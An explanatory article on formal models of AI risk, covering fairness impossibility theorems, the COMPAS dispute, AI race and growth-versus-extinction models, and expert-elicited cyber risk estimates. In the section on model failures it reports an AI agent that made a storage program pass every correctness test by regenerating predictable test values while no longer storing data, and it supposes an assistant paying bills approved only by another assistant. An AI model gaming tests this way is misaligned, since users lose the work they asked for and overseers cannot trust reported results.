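# Formal models of AI risk and their limits for deployed systems

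## What a formal model of AI risk is

A formal model of AI risk is a simplified mathematical description of an AI system that might do harm and of the people it affects. Its conclusions follow by proof or calculation. Computer scientists, statisticians, economists and philosophers build such models to answer questions that would be slow or dangerous to settle by trial and error. Some of these questions concern software in wide use. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), risk assessment tools score more than one million American defendants before trial each year. Other questions concern AI systems that give advice or act on someone's behalf, including systems more capable than any that exist.

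*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves one of the best-known results in the field, that three common definitions of fairness cannot all hold for a risk score except in two special cases. The proof is certain, but its implications for a particular court depend on how closely that court resembles the model. Much of the argument about formal models of AI risk is about how closely they resemble the situations they are applied to.

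### Assumptions, abstractions and theorems

Every model begins with assumptions, statements that its builder takes as given. Some are abstractions, which leave out features of a real system so that the builder can analyse the rest. A model of the solar system, for example, may record only each planet's position over time. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, such a model is incomplete but not false. The assumption that the planets are perfect spheres, by contrast, is false.

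Whether a distortion of that kind does damage depends on the question. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) gives the example of treating stars as spheres. An astrophysicist studying how stars change over billions of years can reasonably do this, but one studying how sound waves cross a star has reason to doubt the assumption. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), a thesis in theoretical computer science, describes two students who built a LEGO elevator for a control theory class. A simple model matched the elevator's movements well enough that they attributed the remaining error to noise, but the controller they designed from that model failed badly. They succeeded only after switching to a more complex model. A model good enough to describe a system may be too crude to use for changing it, which is what most people who cite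 models of AI risk want to do.

A theorem is a statement proved from assumptions, and it holds wherever they hold. An impossibility result is a proof that stated requirements cannot all hold under stated assumptions. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed more than forty impossibility claims relevant to AI and marked several as unproved. They found that some of the theorems were too specific to be of much use or rested on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

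An unrealistic assumption can strengthen a model's result. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that, for every combination of recorded facts about a person, the tool has the exact share of people with those facts who will have the outcome. No real tool has this information, but having it makes the definitions of fairness easier to satisfy. If the definitions conflict even then, they also conflict for a tool with worse information.

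Other unrealistic assumptions make a model more precise. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that advises a defender and an attacker. Their main theorem assumes that whatever one gains, the other loses. They don't believe most real conflicts work this way, but the assumption lets them define help and harm exactly enough to prove something. Readers still have to judge whether messier conflicts would behave the same way.

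A model can match the real thing completely only in small, bounded cases. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and starts again from 0 when the sum passes 255. The model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement fits on one line, so a proof about the model also holds for the circuit's arithmetic, as long as its logic gates behave as specified. The proof doesn't cover speed or heat tolerance, because the model includes neither.

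A deployed system, meaning an AI system in real use together with the people, rules and data around it, has no clear boundary. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding detail to a model of an open, changing system extends what the model covers but cannot, in general, establish that nothing important has been left out.

Lean, a widely used proof checker, tests a proof against the formal statement of the problem. *AutoAssumption* (2026) points out that a person must still confirm that the statement means what the field means by it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker claim than the one the mathematician had in mind.

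### One hundred people and a risk score

The mathematics of fairness starts with counting. Suppose a court uses a tool that gives each defendant a risk score, a number meant to express how likely that person is to be arrested again within a year. The tool flags everyone whose score passes a threshold. The court then releases 100 defendants, whether or not they were flagged, and waits a year.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
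|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (true positives) | 7 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 12 (false negatives) | 63 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group with a new arrest, 30 people in 100, or 30 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool wrongly flagged, 7 of 70, or 10 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed, 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that the tool wrongly flagged, 7 of 100, or 7 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, 18 of 25, or 72 per cent.

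Most of the confusion comes from the denominators. A news story can report the same 7 mistakes as 10 per cent, 7 per cent or, if the reporter counts wrong flags among all flags, 28 per cent, and all three figures are correct. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) separates measures that start from the actual outcome from those that start from the prediction, since a court has only the prediction when it decides. A judge with a flagged defendant wants the positive predictive value, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to ask about the false positive rate.

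These quantities constrain one another. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the equation, in which p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.30/0.70 × 0.28/0.72 × 0.60, which comes to 0.10, as it should. The equation is a small theorem that follows from the definitions alone. It holds for any table of this shape in which no denominator is zero, whether the people in it are defendants or hospital patients.

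A change in the base rate can greatly change how often a flag is right. Pollanen gives base rates of 20 to 30 per cent for any new arrest before trial, but only 2 to 5 per cent in most places for a violent felony arrest. Among 1,000 people, 30 of whom will have a violent arrest, the tool with the same error rates flags 18 of those 30 and 97 of the other 970. Only 18 of the 115 flags are now right, or about 16 per cent, although the tool separates the two groups as well as before.

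Calibration within groups, which needs no threshold, means that in each group a fraction v of the people with score v have the outcome. For example, if 50 women and 200 men have a score of 0.3, then 15 of the women and 60 of the men are arrested again.

The table is itself a formal model, and it drastically simplifies each person to two yes-or-no facts. It also assumes that the court released everyone. A real court that detains the people its tool flags never learns how many of them would have stayed out of trouble.

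### Scores and choices

Formal models of AI risk fall mostly into two families. One describes systems that score people. A model of this kind consists of a population, recorded facts about each person, a division of the population into groups, and a rule that turns the facts into a score. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to medical tests and to online advertising, where the score estimates the probability that someone will click on an ad.

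The other family models the choices of AI agents and assistants. An agent meets a series of situations, picks an action in each, and receives a reward, a number it acts to maximise. The reward may be a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. This family includes the power-seeking theorems, proofs that under stated assumptions most goals favour actions that keep options open. It also includes multiplayer games, such as one between a defender and an attacker who both receive the AI's advice. Levine describes games between programs that read each other's source code before they move.

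The two families of model are not equally easy to test against evidence. A court can compare a risk score with its own arrest records within a year or two. Models of agents, however, often describe something nobody has built. For example, Mattsson and colleagues give their adviser either unlimited computing power or full knowledge of the relevant facts, and acknowledge that any real system would be far more limited. Researchers can still test trained AI systems for the behaviour such a model predicts, but a negative result may mean only that today's systems do not meet the model's assumptions.

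### Three ways a model can fail in use

A formal model's guarantee may not apply in practice because one of its assumptions may be false. For example, a hospital buys a scoring tool whose accuracy guarantee assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's. If a new clinic across town then takes all the mild cases, the hospital's remaining patients will be sicker on average, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

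A variable may measure the wrong thing. For example, a city might train a tool to find flats with dangerous wiring and use tenants' complaints as the recorded outcome, but tenants who fear eviction do not complain.

A formal model may leave out something that drives the outcome. For example, a company might use a model with one AI assistant and one user to prove that the assistant never pays a bill without approval. If the company then installs it in an office where a second assistant approves every request, the first can pay bills that no person has approved.

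The remedies differ. Fresh data can expose the hospital's false assumption, because the new patients will visibly differ from the old ones. More data of the same kind will not help the city, because the problem is its target variable, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. That outcome may differ from what the model's users care about. Levine's example of the same fault is a recommendation system that is meant to benefit its users but measures benefit by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or misinformed can then score well because it holds their attention. No test inside the office's model would reveal the second assistant, so someone has to check the office itself.

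A model's boundary also limits the advice people draw from it. Erica Thompson, who studies how modelling informs decisions, observes in American Scientist's *Models and Mathematics* (2023) that an epidemiologist will frame her advice around the interventions her model contains. Thompson considers this reasonable as long as the politician receiving the advice has other sources to consult.

Real failures often combine these faults. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that was asked to speed up a program that stores data. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them on demand. Whoever wrote the tests had wrongly assumed that predictable values could stand in for real ones, and nobody had written down that a storage program must keep whatever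 its users give it. Better test values would have corrected the false assumption, but the requirement would still have been missing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case in its model, including cases nobody has observed. This is its great advantage over every other kind of evidence, but it does not extend to cases outside the model. Some questions cannot be settled by proof at all. *AutoAssumption* gives the example of the quality of a language model's answers, which researchers have to measure because it depends on statistics of the training data that they do not fully understand.

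Experiments can show cause and effect. If a researcher randomly chooses which judges see risk scores, the researcher can attribute a difference in the judges' decisions to the scores. But if the cases are invented and the judges are volunteers, judges with real defendants and a full docket may not respond the same way.

Records of use, such as court files or a city's logs, come from the real setting and often cover thousands of people, but they contain only what someone chose to write down. They also make it hard to separate causes, since a court that adopts a risk score may appoint new judges in the same year.

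A case study follows one deployment closely enough to show how its parts affected one another. It can refute a claim that something never happens, but it cannot show how often it happens. Researchers can learn from interviews why an official picked one definition of fairness or why a caseworker ignored a flag. But people misremember and have reputations to protect, so an interview is weak evidence that a system worked.

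Investigators get furthest when they combine these methods. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines a tool the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that city staff ran on confidential data, returning only the totals. It also interviewed officials. The totals could show which groups the tool wrongly flagged more often, but not why the city had chosen to equalise the false positive share rather than one of the other measures. That choice depended on how a needless investigation affects the person under suspicion.

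## How simple models frame questions and link disciplines

Amsterdam's officials had to choose one kind of error to equalise because software needs exact instructions. A social worker can act in "the best interests of the child" without ever defining them. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, argue that this demand for exactness can be politically useful. Legislators often word a law vaguely because no majority could agree on anything more specific, which leaves the real choice to people who work under less scrutiny. Whoever builds a model has to put the choice in writing, where others can object to it.

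Abebe and colleagues give the example of a subsidy for households that might suddenly lose income. Suppose a government can help only one of two households. Help would cut the first household's chance of hardship from 50 to 45 per cent, and the second's from 20 to 5 per cent. A government that wants as few cases of hardship as possible will help the second household, but one that wants to protect whoever is in most danger will help the first. Both governments would say they were preventing hardship, yet Abebe and colleagues report that the two goals can lead to exactly opposite rankings of households.

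They call this role of computing "formalizer" and describe three others. Computing can diagnose a problem, as when researchers measured how much worse commercial facial analysis performed on women and on people with darker skin. It can rebut a plan by showing that no tool could carry it out. Their example is the proof that common definitions of fairness conflict. It can also act as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole. For example, people who would not read a book on poverty policy may read one about the algorithms that administer it.

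All of these roles carry risks. A diagnostic measure can turn into a target. If an employer selects one protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another, American regulators treat the gap as strong evidence of discrimination. Some practitioners now enforce that ratio strictly while overlooking other forms of bias. Model builders also tend to use whatever data they have. Some pretrial tools predict missed court dates, which often result from a lack of transport or confusion about the time, whereas bail law is concerned with defendants who flee or commit violence. Finally, a proof that a tool works badly may lead people to improve it when they should be asking whether to use it at all.

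### A race between developers

There is much less data on advanced AI, so more depends on how a model frames the question. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study how competition affects the care developers take. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

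A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 2 and neither knows even its own capability, each has an equal chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But it also raises the chance of disaster in a race it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by ε/2. At full safety the two effects cancel, so neither team gains by lowering its safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

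If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its equilibrium safety level is half its capability. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, 1.5 and 1.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the rival could win by dropping to just under 0.3, and would do so because it prefers a 30 per cent chance of success to none. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, the gap between the two capabilities, because the rival could then overtake it only by giving up all precautions. The leader wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 5/12, or 42 per cent.

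The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for four versions of the race:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams raises the risk in this model, and reducing enmity lowers it. Surprisingly, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but more knowledge is not always worse. The bottom row shows that when enmity is low and cutting corners counts for a lot, teams that know everything about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves.

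Economists had been modelling patent races since the late 1970s, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. Armstrong and colleagues combined this kind of model with ideas from the philosophical literature on catastrophic risk, and researchers in other fields have since adapted the combined model. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, and assumes that a setback harms only the player who took the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study a promise by AI firms to share extreme profits. It points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff to zero after a disaster, so the disaster harms them all equally.

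The model's results depend most on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that a team's AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world. One could reply that the safety variable s measures only the precautions beyond those a working product needs. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out, but maintain that the simple version is enough to give useful insights.

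That defence works better for the trade-off than for the result on information, which depends on teams setting their safety levels without watching how the race unfolds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance as they approach a rising safety threshold. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before rivals can see what a firm has built internally. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. The 2013 model is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between rivals, though it did make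 the value of transparency an open question.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such a race. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

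The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round. The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The main effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm these patterns. The experiment also didn't test the value of ignorance, because every player could see what the rival had done.

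### Growth against extinction

The teams in a race do not consider whether AI is worth the risk to everyone else. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) gives that decision to a single planner who acts for all of society. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. The planner decides how many years to run it.

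The planner decides when to stop the AI by comparing two numbers. The first, v, is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts these at about $250,000 and $40,000 per person in the United States, so v is roughly 6. The second is the growth rate divided by the annual risk, here 10 per cent over 1 per cent, or 10. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with further growth, so v rises. The planner runs the AI until v reaches 10 and then stops.

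How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when log c reaches 4, which means people are about 55 times richer than today. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

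When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. In this case v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher than today. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never starts, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

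His richer model does not require picking a figure. It assumes that all the extinction risk comes at the moment society adopts AI, and calculates the largest risk worth taking. It also assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. "Unlimited consumption" in the table means that AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
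|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk, since the planner then directly weighs deaths prevented against deaths risked. A lower discount rate, which gives the distant future more weight, can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if AI halves them.

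Jones connected the theory of economic growth with the methods health economists use to value lives and with philosophers' arguments about future generations. He also turned the question of whether to halt AI into two narrower questions about how quickly extra wealth loses its value and whether AI would help people live longer. People can reasonably answer these differently. In his model, a poor person gains more from growth than a rich person and would accept a bigger risk.

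The result depends most on the choice of γ, but a less visible assumption matters almost as much. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. A commenter under *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, another LessWrong post, objects that this leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues the risky options. Jones acknowledges that many people do not see the two risks as equal, and says that taking their view could lower the acceptable risk. He adds that he aims to show how the answer varies, not to supply it. This is a better defence of his comparison between values of γ than of the figures of 25 to 30 per cent, which are that high because the planner gives deaths from extinction the same weight as ordinary deaths.

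harsimony, in *Modifying Jones AI dilemma model*, points to a further assumption, that society can decide about AI collectively, and calls it "a big if". The race model shows why it matters. A planner who would never start might still live in a world where two rival teams had started already.

### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Jones had to invent his risk rates, so an obvious next step is to estimate some. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, set out a procedure for doing this. AI companies usually base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which they check with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI systems. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score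 is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it does not measure how many people would misuse the system or how much damage they would do.

The researchers first choose a scenario, break it into quantities that someone could estimate, and estimate each one for a world without AI. For each quantity, they then pick a relevant benchmark and ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on that benchmark. Finally, they combine the answers.

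Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to extort money from small companies. Each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of getting into the network, then a 40 per cent chance of taking control of important files, and then a 10 per cent chance of being paid. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of success. If each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. If AI raises each group's attempts to 12 a year and the chance of payment to 15 per cent, these two modest changes nearly double the expected damage, to $18 million.

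In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert imagined that a particular benchmark task was the hardest an AI could solve, then estimated quantities such as the probability that an attacker using that AI would complete one step of the attack. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. A full set was 50 estimates per expert.

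To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's range of belief, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. Each run uses only one expert, so one person's high estimates stay together instead of being offset by someone else's low ones.

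The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because only the scenario about smaller companies had a panel of human experts. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the human experts' estimates of the rise in total damage were much larger than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Estimated damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average.

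This work combines AI testing, cybersecurity, forecasting research, and safety engineering from nuclear power and aviation. It shifts the question from what an AI can do to how much more harm people would do with it. The answer depends most on whether experts can tell what a benchmark score implies for real attacks.

Calculating risk from expert guesses can give those guesses authority they have not earned, and Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They defend using numbers because numbers let experts see precisely where they disagree. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold can also turn out to be wrong, whereas a forecast that it will rise "significantly" hardly can. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that the American nuclear regulator already relies on expert judgement to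 estimate the risks of power plants. The precedent is imperfect because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, AI developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work inside, while in a traditionally engineered system the design dictates the function.

Publishing numbers to expose disagreement is therefore easier to justify than using them to approve or block a product. The procedure also leaves out some connections that could matter. It does not account for a higher chance of success attracting more attackers, and Murray and colleagues expect it to underestimate rare but enormous losses. As a check, they gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he disputed all three. This suggests that he read carefully, but it does not show that the other nine were right. Attackers seldom publish their failures, so the data needed to check those estimates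 barely exist.

### The forgotten history of test fairness

Armstrong and colleagues, Jones and the SaferAI researchers all built on older fields, but the computer scientists who began to define fairness in the 2010s mostly did not. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace the growing awareness of bias in data-driven systems to the data mining community of the previous fifteen years. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, go back to the years after the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers asked whether the tests used for college admission and hiring were fair to Black applicants. Those researchers wrote down many of the definitions that computer scientists later reinvented.

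Anne Cleary proposed in the 1960s that a test is biased against a group if predictions based on its scores are consistently too low for that group's members. Her definition is closely related to calibration within groups. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that, among applicants who would succeed if admitted, the same share should pass in every group. For a risk score, this means equal error rates among people with the same outcome.

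Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such ideas conflict. He worked with correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two quantities move together. Suppose later performance has a correlation of 0.3 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Each definition of a fair test then requires a different correlation between test scores and group membership. Cleary's definition requires 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A definition in the spirit of Cole's requires 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Another, related to a proposal by Robert Thorndike, requires 0.3, and a rule that scores must not differ between groups at all requires 0. No test can meet more than one of these requirements. All four agree only if group membership has no correlation with performance, although the first three also agree if the test predicts performance perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar conflict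 for risk scores in 2016.

By the end of the 1970s the researchers had still not agreed on a definition. The technical debate faded, and much of what they had learned was forgotten, including their attempts to connect the mathematics to ethics. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt had argued in 1976 that rival definitions reflected different moral positions, such as selecting purely on predicted performance or reserving places for each group. That year Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed out that some definitions led to one conclusion when applied to the people selected and a different one when applied to the people rejected. They recommended that institutions say openly how much they valued each possible outcome.

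Hutchinson and Mitchell also recover a distinction between a fair test and a fair use of a test. Two colleges whose applicants are alike can give the same exam but set different pass marks. Cleary's definition concerns the scores, so the exam meets it at both colleges or at neither. Cole's depends on who passes, so the exam may meet it at one college and fail it at the other.

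## Why common definitions of fairness conflict

The conflict between Cleary's definition and Cole's resurfaced in 2016 in a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The tool draws on a questionnaire that asks about prior arrests, employment, housing and similar matters, but not about race. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial.

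### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They then checked who had gone back to jail on a new charge within two years, and counted every score of 5 or more as a flag.

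| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica compared defendants who had the same outcome and found that both kinds of error by COMPAS favoured white defendants. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had not flagged 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants.

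Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed Equivant, reanalysed the data and rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It compared people who had the same prediction and found that a flag was right about as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a property known as predictive parity.

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on the related ground of calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among defendants with low scores, 29 per cent of white people and 35 per cent of Black people were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 per cent for high ones. Defendants with similar scores therefore had roughly the same rearrest rate whatever their race, and the small differences do not suggest that COMPAS exaggerated the risk from Black defendants.

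Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged medium and high scores into one category. But when they counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates were 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones, a wider relative gap than with the merged category. Their stronger objection was that Northpointe had developed these scores for people on probation or parole, which is a reason to doubt whether Broward County should have used them before trial at all.

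ProPublica replied that Northpointe had considered only the people who use the scores. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told its reporters that a score could be unbiased from a sentencer's point of view and biased from a defendant's. ProPublica added that COMPAS had flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants, although only 51 per cent were arrested again, and 35 per cent of white defendants, although 39 per cent were arrested again. This argument is weaker because the number of flags depends on the threshold. If everyone in a group had a 51 per cent chance of a new arrest and the threshold were 50 per cent, a perfectly calibrated tool would flag them all.

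The two sides' measures are easy to confuse. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) notes that both sound like a demand for equal rates of people wrongly predicted to be high risk. ProPublica itself made a mistake in its reply, describing the 45 per cent as a share of the higher-risk Black defendants when it is a share of the Black defendants with no new arrest. Among flagged defendants, 37 per cent of Black people and 41 per cent of white people had no new arrest, so white defendants did slightly worse on this measure.

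Both sides were right by their own measure. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) confirmed both patterns in data on about 5,000 of the defendants. For example, among people with a score of 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended. They also explained how the patterns were connected. If each risk category has the same rate of reoffending for both races, and Black defendants have a higher rate overall, then a larger share of Black defendants must be in the higher categories, including a larger share of those who do not reoffend.

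### Three conditions that cannot all hold

ProPublica later reported that Kleinberg and his co-authors had downloaded its data hoping to fix the problem, but they proved that it could not be fixed.

Their theorem concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. A positive is a person who has the outcome, such as a new arrest, and a negative is a person who does not. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions on a risk score:

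- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v are positives.
- Balance for the negative class: the negatives in one group have the same average score as the negatives in the other.
- Balance for the positive class: the positives in one group have the same average score as the positives in the other.

The balance conditions extend error rate balance to scores. If Black defendants who did not reoffend had an average score of 0.45, and white defendants who did not reoffend had an average of 0.30, the tool would violate balance for the negative class.

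Theorem 1.1 states that a risk score can meet all three conditions only if the recorded facts allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof uses only simple algebra.

If scores are calibrated within a group and 50 people in it have a score of 0.3, then 15 of those people are positives, which is also the sum of their scores. The same holds for every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positives.

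Now let N be the number of people in the group and μ the number of positives. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. The negatives' scores add up to (N − μ)x and the positives' to μy. Since the total must equal μ,

(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N and writing p for the base rate μ/N gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

This equation describes a straight line on a graph of x against y. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both groups' lines.

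If the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the lines are x = 1 − y and x = ⅔(1 − y). If positives in both groups average y = 0.6, negatives must average x = 0.40 in the group with the higher base rate and about 0.27 in the other, which violates balance for the negative class. The lines meet only where 1 − y is zero, at y = 1 and x = 0. The same is true for any two different base rates, because their lines have different slopes.

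Because scores range from 0 to 1, positives can average 1 only if each of them has a score of 1, and negatives can average 0 only if each of them has a score of 0. Since the scores are calibrated, a tool can achieve this only if the recorded facts determine each person's outcome, which is perfect prediction. This completes the proof for groups with different base rates.

If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same, and a tool can meet all three conditions. One way is to give everybody the base rate as their score, although that score would be useless to a judge.

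The argument applies however the tool produces its scores. Kleinberg and colleagues' model includes tools that know each person's group and tools that randomly treat people with identical records differently, so neither feature avoids the conflict. Statistical parity also fits poorly with the other conditions. It requires groups to have equal average scores, but calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so a calibrated tool can satisfy parity only if the base rates are equal.

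Dropping calibration removes the conflict. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 how to build predictions with equal error rates. Srebro told ProPublica that if equal error rates aren't required, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the tool.

### The same conflict among flags

Courts often act on a category such as "high risk" instead of the exact score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives an easily derived equation for the consequences, which the example of the 100 released defendants illustrated.

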